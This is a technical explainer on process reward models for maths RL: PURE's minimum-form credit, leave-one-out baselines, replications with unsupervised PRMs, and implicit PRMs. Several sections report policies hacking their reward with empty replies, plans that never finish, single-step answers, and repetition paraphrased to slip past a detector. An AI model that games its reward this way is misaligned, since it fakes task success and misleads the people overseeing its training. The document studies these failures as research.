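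A tiny difference in scores can also change which step is the worst, and so cause a large jump in the credit other steps get. Suppose steps 1 and 4 are both bad, with scores of −0.50 and −0.51. Step 4 is the worst, so all four steps get −0.51. If step 4 scores −0.49 instead, step 1 becomes the worst, and steps 2 to 4 get zero. The rule that Jia and colleagues use avoids this jump, since they prove that an error in the scores changes a step's credit by no more than the size of that error. PURE's reweighting smooths the jump, because at T = 0.1 it gives the two bad steps almost equal weight.

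Mistakes that score too high cause a different problem. The PURE model card includes a sample solution to a word problem about plastic flamingos, which gives 30 when the right answer is 24. The second step wrongly counts six birds as pink after the neighbours have painted them white. The PRM scored the four steps 0.80, 0.19, −0.06 and 0.08, so the mistaken second step passed as correct. At T = 0.1, the returns are about −0.02, −0.02, −0.03 and 0.01. The wrong answer is hardly penalised, although the plain sum would have rewarded the solution with 1.00.

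Jia and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their proof. Raising the lowest score raises the credit of every earlier step that shares it, so the policy gains most by working on the lowest-scoring step. The proof does not distinguish between improving that step and only raising its score.

Taking the minimum also ignores most of the PRM's scores. Two solutions whose worst steps both score −0.5 have the same overall return, even if one contains a single mistake and the other contains five. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) criticise PURE for losing this information, especially from the steps with higher scores.

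### The baseline and one-step answers

PURE turns returns into advantages with a leave-one-out baseline, computed separately for the two kinds of reward. For token t of response i, in a group of K responses, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \Big(r_i^{v} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k^{v}\Big) + \sum_{j=t}^{N} r_{i,j}^{*} - b_i$$

$$b_i = \frac{1}{(K-1)\,N}\sum_{k \ne i}\ \sum_{l=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=l}^{N} r_{k,j}^{*}$$

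The first bracket is ordinary RLOO on the verifiable reward, and it drops out for problems without a known answer. The next term is the return from reweighted step scores. PURE places each step's reward on the last token of the step and gives every other token zero. The baseline b_i is the average return per token position in the other responses. *Stop Summation* divides by the maximum length N (8,192 tokens) rather than each response's actual length, to avoid favouring responses of a particular length.

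With such a large N, the baseline is usually close to zero. If the worst step in each of the other responses scores 0.3 and ends at token 800, b_i is 0.3 × 800/8,192, or about 0.03. The advantage is then almost the same as the return, so training usually encourages the steps up to and including the worst one if the lowest score is positive, and discourages them if it is negative. In the flawless solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the weak third step gets an advantage of about +0.27 and the better fourth step gets −0.03. That penalty is tiny, so the main drawback of the zero rule is that good steps after the worst one get almost no reward.

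*Stop Summation* also tried a step-level baseline, which subtracts the average reward per step in the other responses from every step's reward. When that average is positive, responses with more steps lose more reward, because it is subtracted once per step. For example, if the average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total process reward of 0.6, a response with one step ends up with 0.5, while a response with six steps ends up with 0.

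PURE splits a response into steps at every double line break, so the policy controls how many times the step-level baseline is subtracted. The easiest way for the policy to avoid these subtractions is to stop writing double line breaks. In PURE's training log, the run with the step-level baseline ended up with one very long step per answer. The PRM then gives a single score for the whole response, and no step-by-step credit remains. The token-level baseline subtracts the same amount from every token in a response, so dividing the text differently doesn't change the amount subtracted.

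### Why short and empty answers score well

Taking the minimum gives the policy an incentive to write less, and a better baseline doesn't remove it. If the remaining steps keep their scores, deleting a step can raise the lowest score but never reduce it. An answer such as "Thank you." contains no mistake, and the PRM may give it a high score because its input is only the problem and the text so far, which doesn't show that the answer ends there. In the process-only runs, the policy eventually learned to exploit this.

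The minimum therefore meets only one of *Cliff*'s two conditions. Adding text before the first mistake cannot raise a wrong response's return. But a correct solution whose weakest step scores 0.6 still gets a lower return than an irrelevant pleasantry that scores 0.9.

Responses that plan but never solve the problem have the same advantage. Pan and colleagues say that taking the minimum stops this behaviour, and it does remove one cause, because training no longer reinforces the planning steps of a response whose solution fails. But in the nine-step example, the three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, so a response that stopped after them would have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. Once the policy happens to write such a response, training will favour it over a full attempt that fails.

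Other ways of using step scores share this weakness. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on process rewards alone, comparing each score with an average instead of taking the minimum. The model's responses also shrank, eventually to short, meaningless strings.

The verifiable reward in PURE's advantage counters this incentive, because an empty response cannot earn that reward. A correct answer adds 1 to the return, so a correct solution whose weakest step scores above −0.1 earns more than a pleasantry scored at 0.9. When a problem has no known answer, or the policy cannot yet solve it, the pleasantry can still earn more than a real attempt.

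## Did minimum-form credit keep training stable?

Taking the minimum kept training stable for much longer than summing did, but not indefinitely. How long depended on the PRM. In PURE's experiments, summed scores ruined the policy after about 25 training updates, while training with the minimum stayed stable for about 270. Another group later ran the same code with two other PRMs. One led to reward hacking on all three models they trained, sometimes in under 50 updates, and the other caused no hacking on two of them.

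### The test against summed scores

*Stop Summation*, the PURE paper, trained three of Alibaba's base models: Qwen2.5-7B and the maths-focused Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They were trained on about 8,000 of the harder problems in MATH. Each policy update used eight responses to each of 64 problems.

The developers made the PRM by training another copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, a dataset of solutions whose steps people had marked right or wrong. It was strong for early 2025, with an average F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench. That was one point above the model that Zhang and colleagues tested, which was trained on human labels.

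The experiments compared three rewards:

- **Process only.** The PRM scores every step, and training uses no known answers.
- **Verifiable only.** This is outcome-only training, with known answers to all the problems.
- **Mixed.** The PRM scores every step, and a randomly chosen tenth of the problems, about 800, also carry the verifiable reward.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both runs that summed the step scores collapsed at about update 25, including the one with the mixed reward. By update 80, their average benchmark scores were around 30 per cent, well below the untrained model's 39.5. According to PURE's training log, the process reward was higher by update 300, but almost no answers were right.

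With minimum-form credit, the process-only run stayed stable until about update 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose. Every process-only experiment eventually failed this way, but Cheng and colleagues report that the mixed run stayed stable for all 500 updates.

The figure of 270 makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the process-only runs used half the learning rate of the others. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find an exploit. The mixed runs used the standard rate, so they are a cleaner comparison, and in them the minimum's advantage over the sum was even larger.

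The developers noticed the hacking because they were still checking final answers, even though process-only training did not use them. Someone who relies on process rewards because there are no known answers would need another sign, such as a sudden drop in response length.

According to the training log, the sum also trained stably when the developers supplied answers to all 8,000 problems instead of 800. It reached an average of 51.2 per cent, while the minimum reached 50.9 with the same answers. The choice between sum and minimum made a visible difference only when answers were scarce.

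That seems to conflict with the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where summing the scores caused training to collapse even though every problem had a success reward. A likely reason is that their PRM never scored a step below zero, whereas PURE's gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. With PURE's PRM, padding a solution with careless steps can therefore lower its summed score.

The choice of baseline mattered less. *Stop Summation* tried the mixed reward on Qwen2.5-7B with four ways of estimating advantages, and all four performed similarly up to update 150. The one that subtracted no baseline spiked suddenly at about update 220. A learned value network, as in PPO, was slightly steadier near the end but took about 30 per cent more computing time per pass, so the developers kept the leave-one-out baseline.

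### How much accuracy improved

*Stop Summation* tested the trained models on five maths benchmarks: MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC23. The last column of the table leaves out AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

| Average accuracy, per cent | Untrained | Process only | Verifiable only | Mixed | Lead of mixed over verifiable only | Same lead without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
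| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The developers' best-known result is the 53.3 per cent in the first row, which is 5 points higher than the verifiable-only model's score. AMC23, a small test of 40 problems, accounts for 4.5 of those points. The mixed model solved 33 of its problems, nine more than the verifiable-only model.

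Other runs in the log suggest that 33 was a lucky score. The developers repeated the mixed training on the same model with different amounts of data. The model solved 26 of the AMC23 problems with only 80 known answers, 29 with 8,000 answers, and 27 with 80,000 problems, of which 8,000 had answers. The five-benchmark averages for these runs were 48.3, 50.9 and 49.4 per cent. The developers concluded that more data and more answers do not always help. Without AMC23, though, all four mixed runs average between 44.1 and 46.0 per cent, and the verifiable-only run averages 45.3, so there may be little difference between the runs to explain.

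On the other two models, the mixed model still leads by about 3.4 points. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-7B, where the mixed model scored 4 to 5 points higher on each of the three larger benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, half of the lead comes from AIME 2024, where the mixed model solved five of 30 problems and the verifiable-only model solved three.

All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. The developers saved the model every 50 updates, so a run of 500 updates gave them ten to choose from. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the score, and the more results there are, the larger the increase. This probably put process-only training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a disadvantage, because it had only five usable checkpoints before the hacking began. *Stop Summation* also doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of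 any gap is due to chance.

Process-only training scored 1.0 and 1.8 points higher than verifiable-only training on the two larger models and 0.3 lower on the smallest. A policy trained without the correct answers therefore did about as well as one trained with answers to all 8,000 problems. The method still depends on human effort, because people had to label the steps in PRM800K, but a developer can reuse the PRM on new problems that have no known answers.

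Runs with process rewards also learned faster, reaching the same MATH-500 accuracy as verifiable-only training in about 30 per cent as many updates, even though the process-only runs used half the learning rate. Computing time fell by less, because a 7-billion-parameter PRM has to score every response.

### How the policy still got around the reward

*Stop Summation* describes three kinds of hacking. In one, the policy plans but never solves the problem, which the plain sum encourages. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps with headings. The last step, titled "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", described adding the earlier results but gave no value.

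Another kind was the one-step answer, which the step-level baseline encouraged. In one example, the policy had to find the median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. In a single step, it misplaced the corners and got √545 instead of 30. Changing the baseline fixed this problem.

The process-only runs ended in the third kind, with replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all.

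One remedy the developers proposed was to include some known answers, as the mixed reward does. They left the other, a generative PRM, for later work. A generative PRM is a language model that writes out its judgement of a solution, and it can be hacked too. In *ScalePRM*, when training placed no constraints on the format of responses, the reward from generative PRMs reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. With a more careful reward design, one of the same PRMs trained a better policy than known answers did. Generative PRMs may therefore still help, but the reward still has to be designed well.

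Rewards based on known answers can also fail, because a verifier may accept a highly repetitive response if its answer is right. The developers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the mixed reward and doubled the weight of the process rewards. Training went well until update 360. Wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but this did no harm because they earned no verifiable reward. At update 361, the policy began to write highly repetitive responses that reached the right answer, and some hit the length limit. The verifier accepted them, and by update 365 both the rewards and the accuracy had collapsed.

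The reward didn't discourage the repetition. The verifier checks only the final answer, and repeating a correct step doesn't lower the minimum. Once a few repetitive responses had been rewarded for a right answer, training made every token in them more likely, including the repeated ones.

The developers then tried giving these repetitive responses a reward of 0, detecting repetition by looking for stretches of text that occur more than once. The policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the detector missed, and training still collapsed. The PRM did not catch the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it. The developers describe this collapse only for a run with doubled process rewards, so it doesn't show how often the normal mixture would fail this way.

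### The same credit rule with other PRMs

The most informative outside test came in May 2026 from a group at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, wanted a PRM that needs neither human labels nor known answers. They started from a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and used its own sense of where a solution goes wrong:

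1. They show the model a solution with a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next step, as if that were the first error.
2. They compute how probable the model finds those signs. The signs should look more probable when the minus is in the right place.
3. They do this for about 13 solutions in one prompt, since a model judges more reliably when it can compare several.
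4. They use reinforcement learning to train a PRM that places the first error where this score is high.

For comparison, they trained a supervised PRM from the same starting model on the same PRM800K solutions, this time with the human labels. They then ran PURE's code with each PRM on the same three policy models PURE's developers had used. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for 532 updates per run.

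The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over these runs. An asterisk means the policy hacked the PRM in at least one run, in which case the score comes from the last checkpoint before the hacking. The averages are unweighted means of the three benchmarks.

| Policy model | Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable only | 74.1 ± 0.8 | 34.2 ± 1.0 | 34.8 ± 1.0 | 47.7 |
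| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised PRM | hacked too fast to evaluate | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised PRM, mixed* | 75.4 ± 0.0 | 29.4 ± 4.7 | 36.9 ± 0.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsupervised PRM* | 73.2 ± 0.4 | 35.0 ± 1.3 | 37.5 ± 1.1 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsupervised PRM, mixed* | 73.2 ± 1.4 | 35.8 ± 0.6 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable only | 80.1 ± 0.8 | 35.9 ± 0.4 | 41.8 ± 0.4 | 52.6 |
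| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised PRM, alone or mixed | hacked too fast to evaluate | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Unsupervised PRM | 82.9 ± 0.4 | 37.9 ± 1.0 | 42.1 ± 1.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Unsupervised PRM, mixed | 82.1 ± 1.3 | 36.3 ± 2.2 | 43.8 ± 0.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Verifiable only | 70.0 ± 0.4 | 26.0 ± 0.2 | 33.5 ± 1.0 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised PRM* | 74.7 ± 0.3 | 27.8 ± 0.6 | 35.0 ± 1.0 | 45.8 |
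| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised PRM, mixed* | 74.4 ± 1.2 | 28.7 ± 1.3 | 36.3 ± 0.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupervised PRM | 73.5 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 0.8 | 36.6 ± 0.6 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupervised PRM, mixed | 74.3 ± 0.5 | 31.5 ± 0.8 | 35.8 ± 0.5 | 47.2 |

The mixed row for Qwen2.5-7B with the supervised PRM covers only two runs, because the third failed before the first checkpoint.

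Training with the supervised PRM led to reward hacking on all three models, with or without verifiable rewards. It took fewer than 50 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several hundred on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The policies ended up writing nothing or a couple of line breaks, which the PRM rewarded with about 0.65.

With the unsupervised PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training with no sign of hacking, even when the PRM was the only source of reward. Qwen2.5-7B hacked the PRM at around update 100 by writing one correct opening sentence and stopping. For example, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it set out the two cases and went no further, and the PRM scored this response at 0.99. Taking the minimum creates this incentive to write less.

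### The PRM against the credit rule

PURE's developers kept the same PRM and replaced the sum with the minimum, which delayed the failure on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from about update 25 to about update 270. Gadetsky and colleagues kept the minimum and switched to an unsupervised PRM. On the same model, training had failed within 50 updates with the original PRM, but ran for 532 updates without failing with the new one. The choice of PRM therefore matters at least as much as the credit rule. Neither group trained with the unsupervised PRM and summed scores, so nobody knows whether a PRM that robust would need the minimum.

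The learning rate complicates the comparison slightly. Gadetsky and colleagues used the standard rate throughout, twice the rate PURE's developers used for process-only training. The higher rate may have sped up the collapse of their process-only runs, but it can't explain the difference in the mixed runs, where both groups used the same rate. In those runs, PURE's developers had 500 stable updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the new supervised PRM failed almost at once. Both PRMs learned from human labels in PRM800K but started from different language models. Pan and colleagues' claim that taking the minimum suppresses reward hacking and gives strong results with little supervision fits PURE's own runs better than those of Gadetsky and colleagues.

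The usual tests of a PRM would not have predicted that Qwen2.5-Math-7B would learn to hack PURE's PRM but not the unsupervised one. The supervised and unsupervised PRMs were almost equally accurate at picking the best of eight answers, averaging 60.0 and 60.1 per cent. The unsupervised PRM was worse than PURE's at finding errors, averaging about 48 on ProcessBench against 57.5.

Gadetsky and colleagues ran one more experiment to find out why their unsupervised PRM was harder to hack than the supervised one. The two differed in both labels and training method, so they trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised method on labels from the unsupervised PRM. When they used this third PRM to train Qwen2.5-7B, the empty responses disappeared, but the policy still hacked the reward by writing the whole solution as one long step. This suggests that the labels, more than the training method, determine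 which kind of hacking occurs, though they tested only one policy model. The experiment doesn't explain what is wrong with the human labels.

### Whether the gains replicated

The largest gain in these experiments was on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where training on the unsupervised PRM alone scored an average of 4.1 points higher than training on the verifiable reward. The gap is well outside the spread between runs on all three benchmarks. But the verifiable-only runs were weak. They scored 43.2 per cent, while PURE's developers reached 46.0 on the same benchmarks with the same model and kind of reward. PURE's developers reported their best checkpoint, which explains some of the difference. Against their figure, the gain would be 1.3 points.

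The two groups' results agree most closely on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where their verifiable-only averages on the three shared benchmarks are 52.7 and 52.6 per cent. Process-only training added 2.2 points in PURE's experiments and 1.7 in the later ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, it added 2.4 and 0.9 points respectively. These gains are modest, but both groups found them, using different PRMs and no known answers in the process-only training.

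The benefit of mixing in some known answers did not replicate. In PURE's experiments, the mixed reward beat process-only training by 2 to 4 points on every model. With the unsupervised PRM, adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems lowered the average by 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is within the noise. Verifiable rewards did not reliably delay hacking either. In one run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the policy hacked the supervised PRM sooner with the verifiable reward than without it. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that a larger share of known answers, or a different weighting, might help.

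Other groups have tested simpler methods, related to PURE, that give one reward to the whole response. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues compared the minimum, mean and maximum of the step scores with their own weighted average. They argue that the minimum puts too much weight on detours, and that combining the scores into one number doesn't prevent hacking. Their experiments don't test PURE directly, because it credits steps separately, but it has the same weakness with detours.

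In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a policy was trained on a blend of the average step score and the outcome reward. It learned to write long, repetitive steps, and its accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training. Including the outcome reward did not make up for the poorly designed process reward.

Agrawal and colleagues rewarded responses with the product of their step scores, which also punishes a single bad step severely. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500 was 14.2 per cent with this reward and 39.8 per cent with outcome-only GRPO. Another version, also without verifiable rewards, summed the later step scores and compared them with the group average, and it reached 34.0 per cent. So punishing the weakest step is not always safer than summing step scores. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the product reward lowered accuracy by less than one point.

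They also scored the responses with a second PRM that was not used in training. Responses from the policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 under the PRM used in training and 0.03 under the second one. Responses from a policy trained with their own method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. A large gap between two PRMs' scores can therefore reveal hacking even without known answers to check against.

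## How can a model trained only on final answers score single steps?

Most of the PRMs described so far learned from step labels, which cost far more than labels for final answers. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) showed how to train a reward model on final answers alone and still score every step, or even every token. They call this model an implicit PRM. The method depends on the form they chose for the outcome reward.

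### A reward made from two language models

An ordinary ORM is a language model with an extra output that gives one number for a finished response. An implicit PRM has no extra output. It compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. One is the reference model, π_ref, which stays fixed. The other, π_φ, starts as a copy of the reference model and changes during training. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

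$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. This form comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method for training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Each training response has a label l, which is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

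$$\mathcal{L} = -\,l \log \sigma(r(y)) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any reward to a number between 0 and 1, and a reward of zero to 0.5. Minimising the loss makes correct responses more likely than under the reference model, and incorrect ones less likely.

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the reward splits into one term per token. The sum of the first t terms is the score of a prefix, meaning the response up to token t:

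$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The reward for a step is the sum of the terms for its tokens, which equals the change in q from the start of the step to its end.

### What the score of a prefix means

Any total can be split into parts, but these parts have a definite meaning. Yuan and colleagues' main proposition is that

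$$q_t = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The right-hand side is a long calculation, a kind of average over the rewards of every possible response the reference model could generate from the prefix. The left-hand side gives the same number directly from the prefix, without generating anything.

The proof takes two lines. Let p be the prefix and c a continuation, and leave out the prompt. Since e^{r/β} is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, its average over continuations is

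$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid p)\,\frac{\pi_\phi(p)\,\pi_\phi(c \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid p)} = \frac{\pi_\phi(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)} \sum_c \pi_\phi(c \mid p)$$

$$= \frac{\pi_\phi(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)}$$

The last sum is 1 because it adds up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives q_t.

The exponential gives high rewards extra weight, so the prefix score is at least the mean reward over continuations and at most the maximum:

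$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)] \;\le\; q_t \;\le\; \max_y r(y)$$

In the ticket problem, suppose β is 1, the prefix is "Five tickets cost 60 euros. The discount is", and only two continuations are possible. One gives the right discount and ends in 54, while the other gives the wrong discount and ends in 50. The trained model gives the prefix a probability of 0.6, the right continuation 0.9, and the wrong one 0.1. The reference model gives all three 0.5.

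| | Trained model | Reference model | Ratio | Reward (log of ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Prefix and right continuation | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 2.16 | 0.77 |
| Prefix and wrong continuation | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.24 | −1.43 |

The reference model writes each continuation half the time, so the average ratio is (2.16 + 0.24)/2 = 1.2, which equals the prefix's ratio of 0.6/0.5. The prefix score of 0.18 lies between the mean reward of −0.33 and the maximum of 0.77.

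Both responses get the same score, 0.18, for the prefix they share. Subtracting that score from each total leaves 0.59 for the right continuation and −1.61 for the wrong one.

Yuan and colleagues match the two bounds to two kinds of Monte Carlo labels, the mean to soft labels and the maximum to hard ones. They argue that soft labels tend to be too low, because a weak model often fails from a good prefix, and that hard labels tend to be too high. A score between the two might be more accurate. But this argument doesn't show that implicit scores are better, because the bounds apply to the reward model's own rewards, while real Monte Carlo labels come from checking answers.

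If the rewards stay the same while β changes, the prefix score approaches their mean for a very large β and their maximum for a very small one. For two given models, however, changing β only rescales the score and both bounds by the same factor, so developers can't use it to move the score between the bounds without retraining.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof doesn't use the training labels, so the identity would hold even for two untrained models. Suppose the trained model in the example instead assigns 0.1 to the right continuation and 0.9 to the wrong one. The full ratios become 0.24 and 2.16, their average is still 1.2, and the prefix still scores 0.18. The identity still holds, although the model now rewards the wrong answer.

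The proposition therefore guarantees only that prefix scores agree with the reward model's own outcome scores. Prefix scores reflect the real chance of success only if those outcome scores are accurate over all the continuations the reference model might write. Yuan and colleagues trained on eight responses per problem, so for most prefixes, almost none of the continuations in the average had a label.

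Training also allows many ways of dividing the total reward among the steps. If a three-step response has a total reward of 2, the loss is the same whether the steps earn 2, 0 and 0 or 0, 0 and 2. Other responses that share some of the steps rule out some divisions, but long solutions share little text.

Even if the outcome scores were accurate, a prefix score would not be a success rate. Applying σ to the rewards in the example gives the two finished responses 68 and 19 per cent chances of being right. Their average is 44 per cent, but applying σ to the prefix score gives 55 per cent.

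The same score is also not equally good evidence on easy and hard problems. Suppose the reference model already solves a problem 90 per cent of the time. Training can raise the total probability of right responses from 0.9 to at most 1, so on average they can become only 1.11 times as likely. Yuan and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which limits the average reward for the reference model's right responses to 0.05 × log 1.11, or about 0.005, equivalent to a 50.1 per cent probability of being right. The trained model can still rank responses to this problem well by making the wrong ones much less likely. But right responses to a hard problem can get higher rewards, because their probability can rise by a larger factor.

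### Choosing among finished answers

Yuan and colleagues tested implicit PRMs with best-of-N selection, scoring each response by its lowest step reward. They collected 33,000 maths problems, sampled eight solutions to each from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained copies of the same model as reward models. For comparison, they trained a PRM on the same data with labels from Math-Shepherd, a Monte Carlo method that generates eight continuations from every step.

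The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when each reward model chose one of 64 answers. DPO and KTO are preference-training methods that Yuan and colleagues used in place of the cross-entropy loss. The last row uses the untrained Llama model's log-probabilities as rewards, with no reference model.

| Accuracy, per cent | Mistral-7B answers | Llama-3.1-8B answers | Llama-3.1-70B answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
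| No selection | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 49.5 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 47.2 |

The cross-entropy version matched Math-Shepherd labelling, and the DPO version, which learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, did better. The KTO version was worse than both Math-Shepherd labelling and the untrained model, although the paper's introduction describes all the versions as better than the baselines. The cross-entropy version was also worse at choosing answers than a simple majority vote, but weighting the votes by its scores beat the simple vote.

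The clearer advantage of an implicit PRM is that it takes less computation to train. Math-Shepherd needs 80 continuations to label a ten-step solution, and collecting its data and training its model took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version of the implicit PRM. Using an implicit PRM takes more computation, because two models have to process every response. Yuan and colleagues could drop the reference model in best-of-N selection without losing accuracy. They expect it to be more useful in reinforcement learning, where it reduces the reward for tokens to which it already assigns high probability and so keeps the policy from overtraining on them.

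Yuan and colleagues also tested whether step labels would help by training the DPO version further on those from Math-Shepherd. Averaged over selection from 4, 16 and 64 answers, accuracy was 50.4 per cent before this training and 50.1 per cent after it. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since theirs were noisy and another training method might have used them better. The test also measured only how well the model chose among finished answers. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, human step labels made no difference to answer selection either, but they greatly improved a PRM's ability to find errors.

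### Judging unfinished solutions

Credit assignment depends on the scores of unfinished solutions. Beam search tests these scores more directly than best-of-N, which hardly tests them. The policy starts N solutions, and after each step the search keeps the b that the reward model scores highest. The policy then continues each of these in N/b ways, so there are N again. If the reward model's scores are wrong, the search will discard good solutions before they are finished.

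*Linking Process to Outcome* compared several reward models in this way, training all of them on the same data. With N at 100 and reward models built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, beam search solved 47.5 per cent of MATH-500 with the implicit PRM and 58.1 per cent with a plain ORM. Neither reward model was trained on step labels, so the ORM had no advantage there. However, the paper introduces a rival method, and that method's developers reimplemented the implicit PRM themselves, so poor tuning could explain part of the gap.

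The paper's full results help separate the effect of judging prefixes from the effect of choosing the final solution. If the search keeps all N solutions at every step, it discards nothing and becomes ordinary best-of-N. The table shows the results for N = 8 with reward models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Accuracy on MATH-500, per cent | Keep all 8 | Keep 4 | Keep 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ORM | 54.6 | 57.7 | 56.3 |
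| PRM trained on step labels | 53.6 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| Implicit PRM | 54.1 | 50.3 | 46.3 |

The implicit PRM was as good as the others at choosing between finished solutions, but accuracy fell by almost 8 points when the search also used it to choose which unfinished ones to keep. Discarding solutions at random would probably have done less harm, which suggests that its scores for unfinished solutions were misleading as well as noisy. The pattern was similar with Llama-3.1-8B. With the reward model built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, discarding solutions lowered accuracy by only 2 points, but that model was already 4 points behind the ORM when the search kept every solution.

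In separate best-of-N tests from the same paper, the implicit PRM did better than the ORM in eight of ten comparisons on MATH-500 and worse in seven of ten on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school word problems. *Linking Process to Outcome* attributes the implicit PRM's weakness to training that constrains only the total reward, not how one step relates to the next.

### Sensitivity to wording

Another weakness comes from the log-ratio itself. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared log-ratio reward models with ordinary ones that have a separate scoring output. The two models in each comparison started from the same language model and used the same data and loss. They were trained on pairs of better and worse responses and tested only on whole responses, so the results apply only indirectly to single steps.

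After training on RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions, the ordinary models and the log-ratio models each ranked about 97 per cent of new pairs from the same set correctly. Razin and colleagues then tested them on another maths benchmark, whose solutions had similar content but different wording. The ordinary models ranked 98.8 per cent of these pairs correctly and the log-ratio models 51.5 per cent, barely better than guessing.

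A log-ratio reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens. At each position, the probabilities of all possible tokens must sum to 1. If training makes "The discount is 6 euros" more likely, it must make other sentences less likely, possibly including "We save 6 euros", which is just as correct. An ordinary reward model scores its internal representation of the text. That representation is similar for both sentences, so training on one also raises the score of the other.

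Razin and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment in which they trained reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. The log-ratio models ranked the original responses perfectly but got only about 2 per cent of paraphrased pairs right, because training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The ordinary models ranked both sets perfectly.

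Razin and colleagues also ruled out a more obvious explanation, proving that a log-ratio reward model doesn't have to learn to solve problems before it can score solutions. It might seem to need this ability because raising its reward for right responses means making them more likely. They confirmed this experimentally on the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Their log-ratio models recognised valid routes 99.3 per cent of the time but never produced one. Yuan and colleagues' implicit PRMs fit this result. Cross-entropy training made the Llama model useful for scoring solutions, but its own accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 45.2 to 28.6 per cent.

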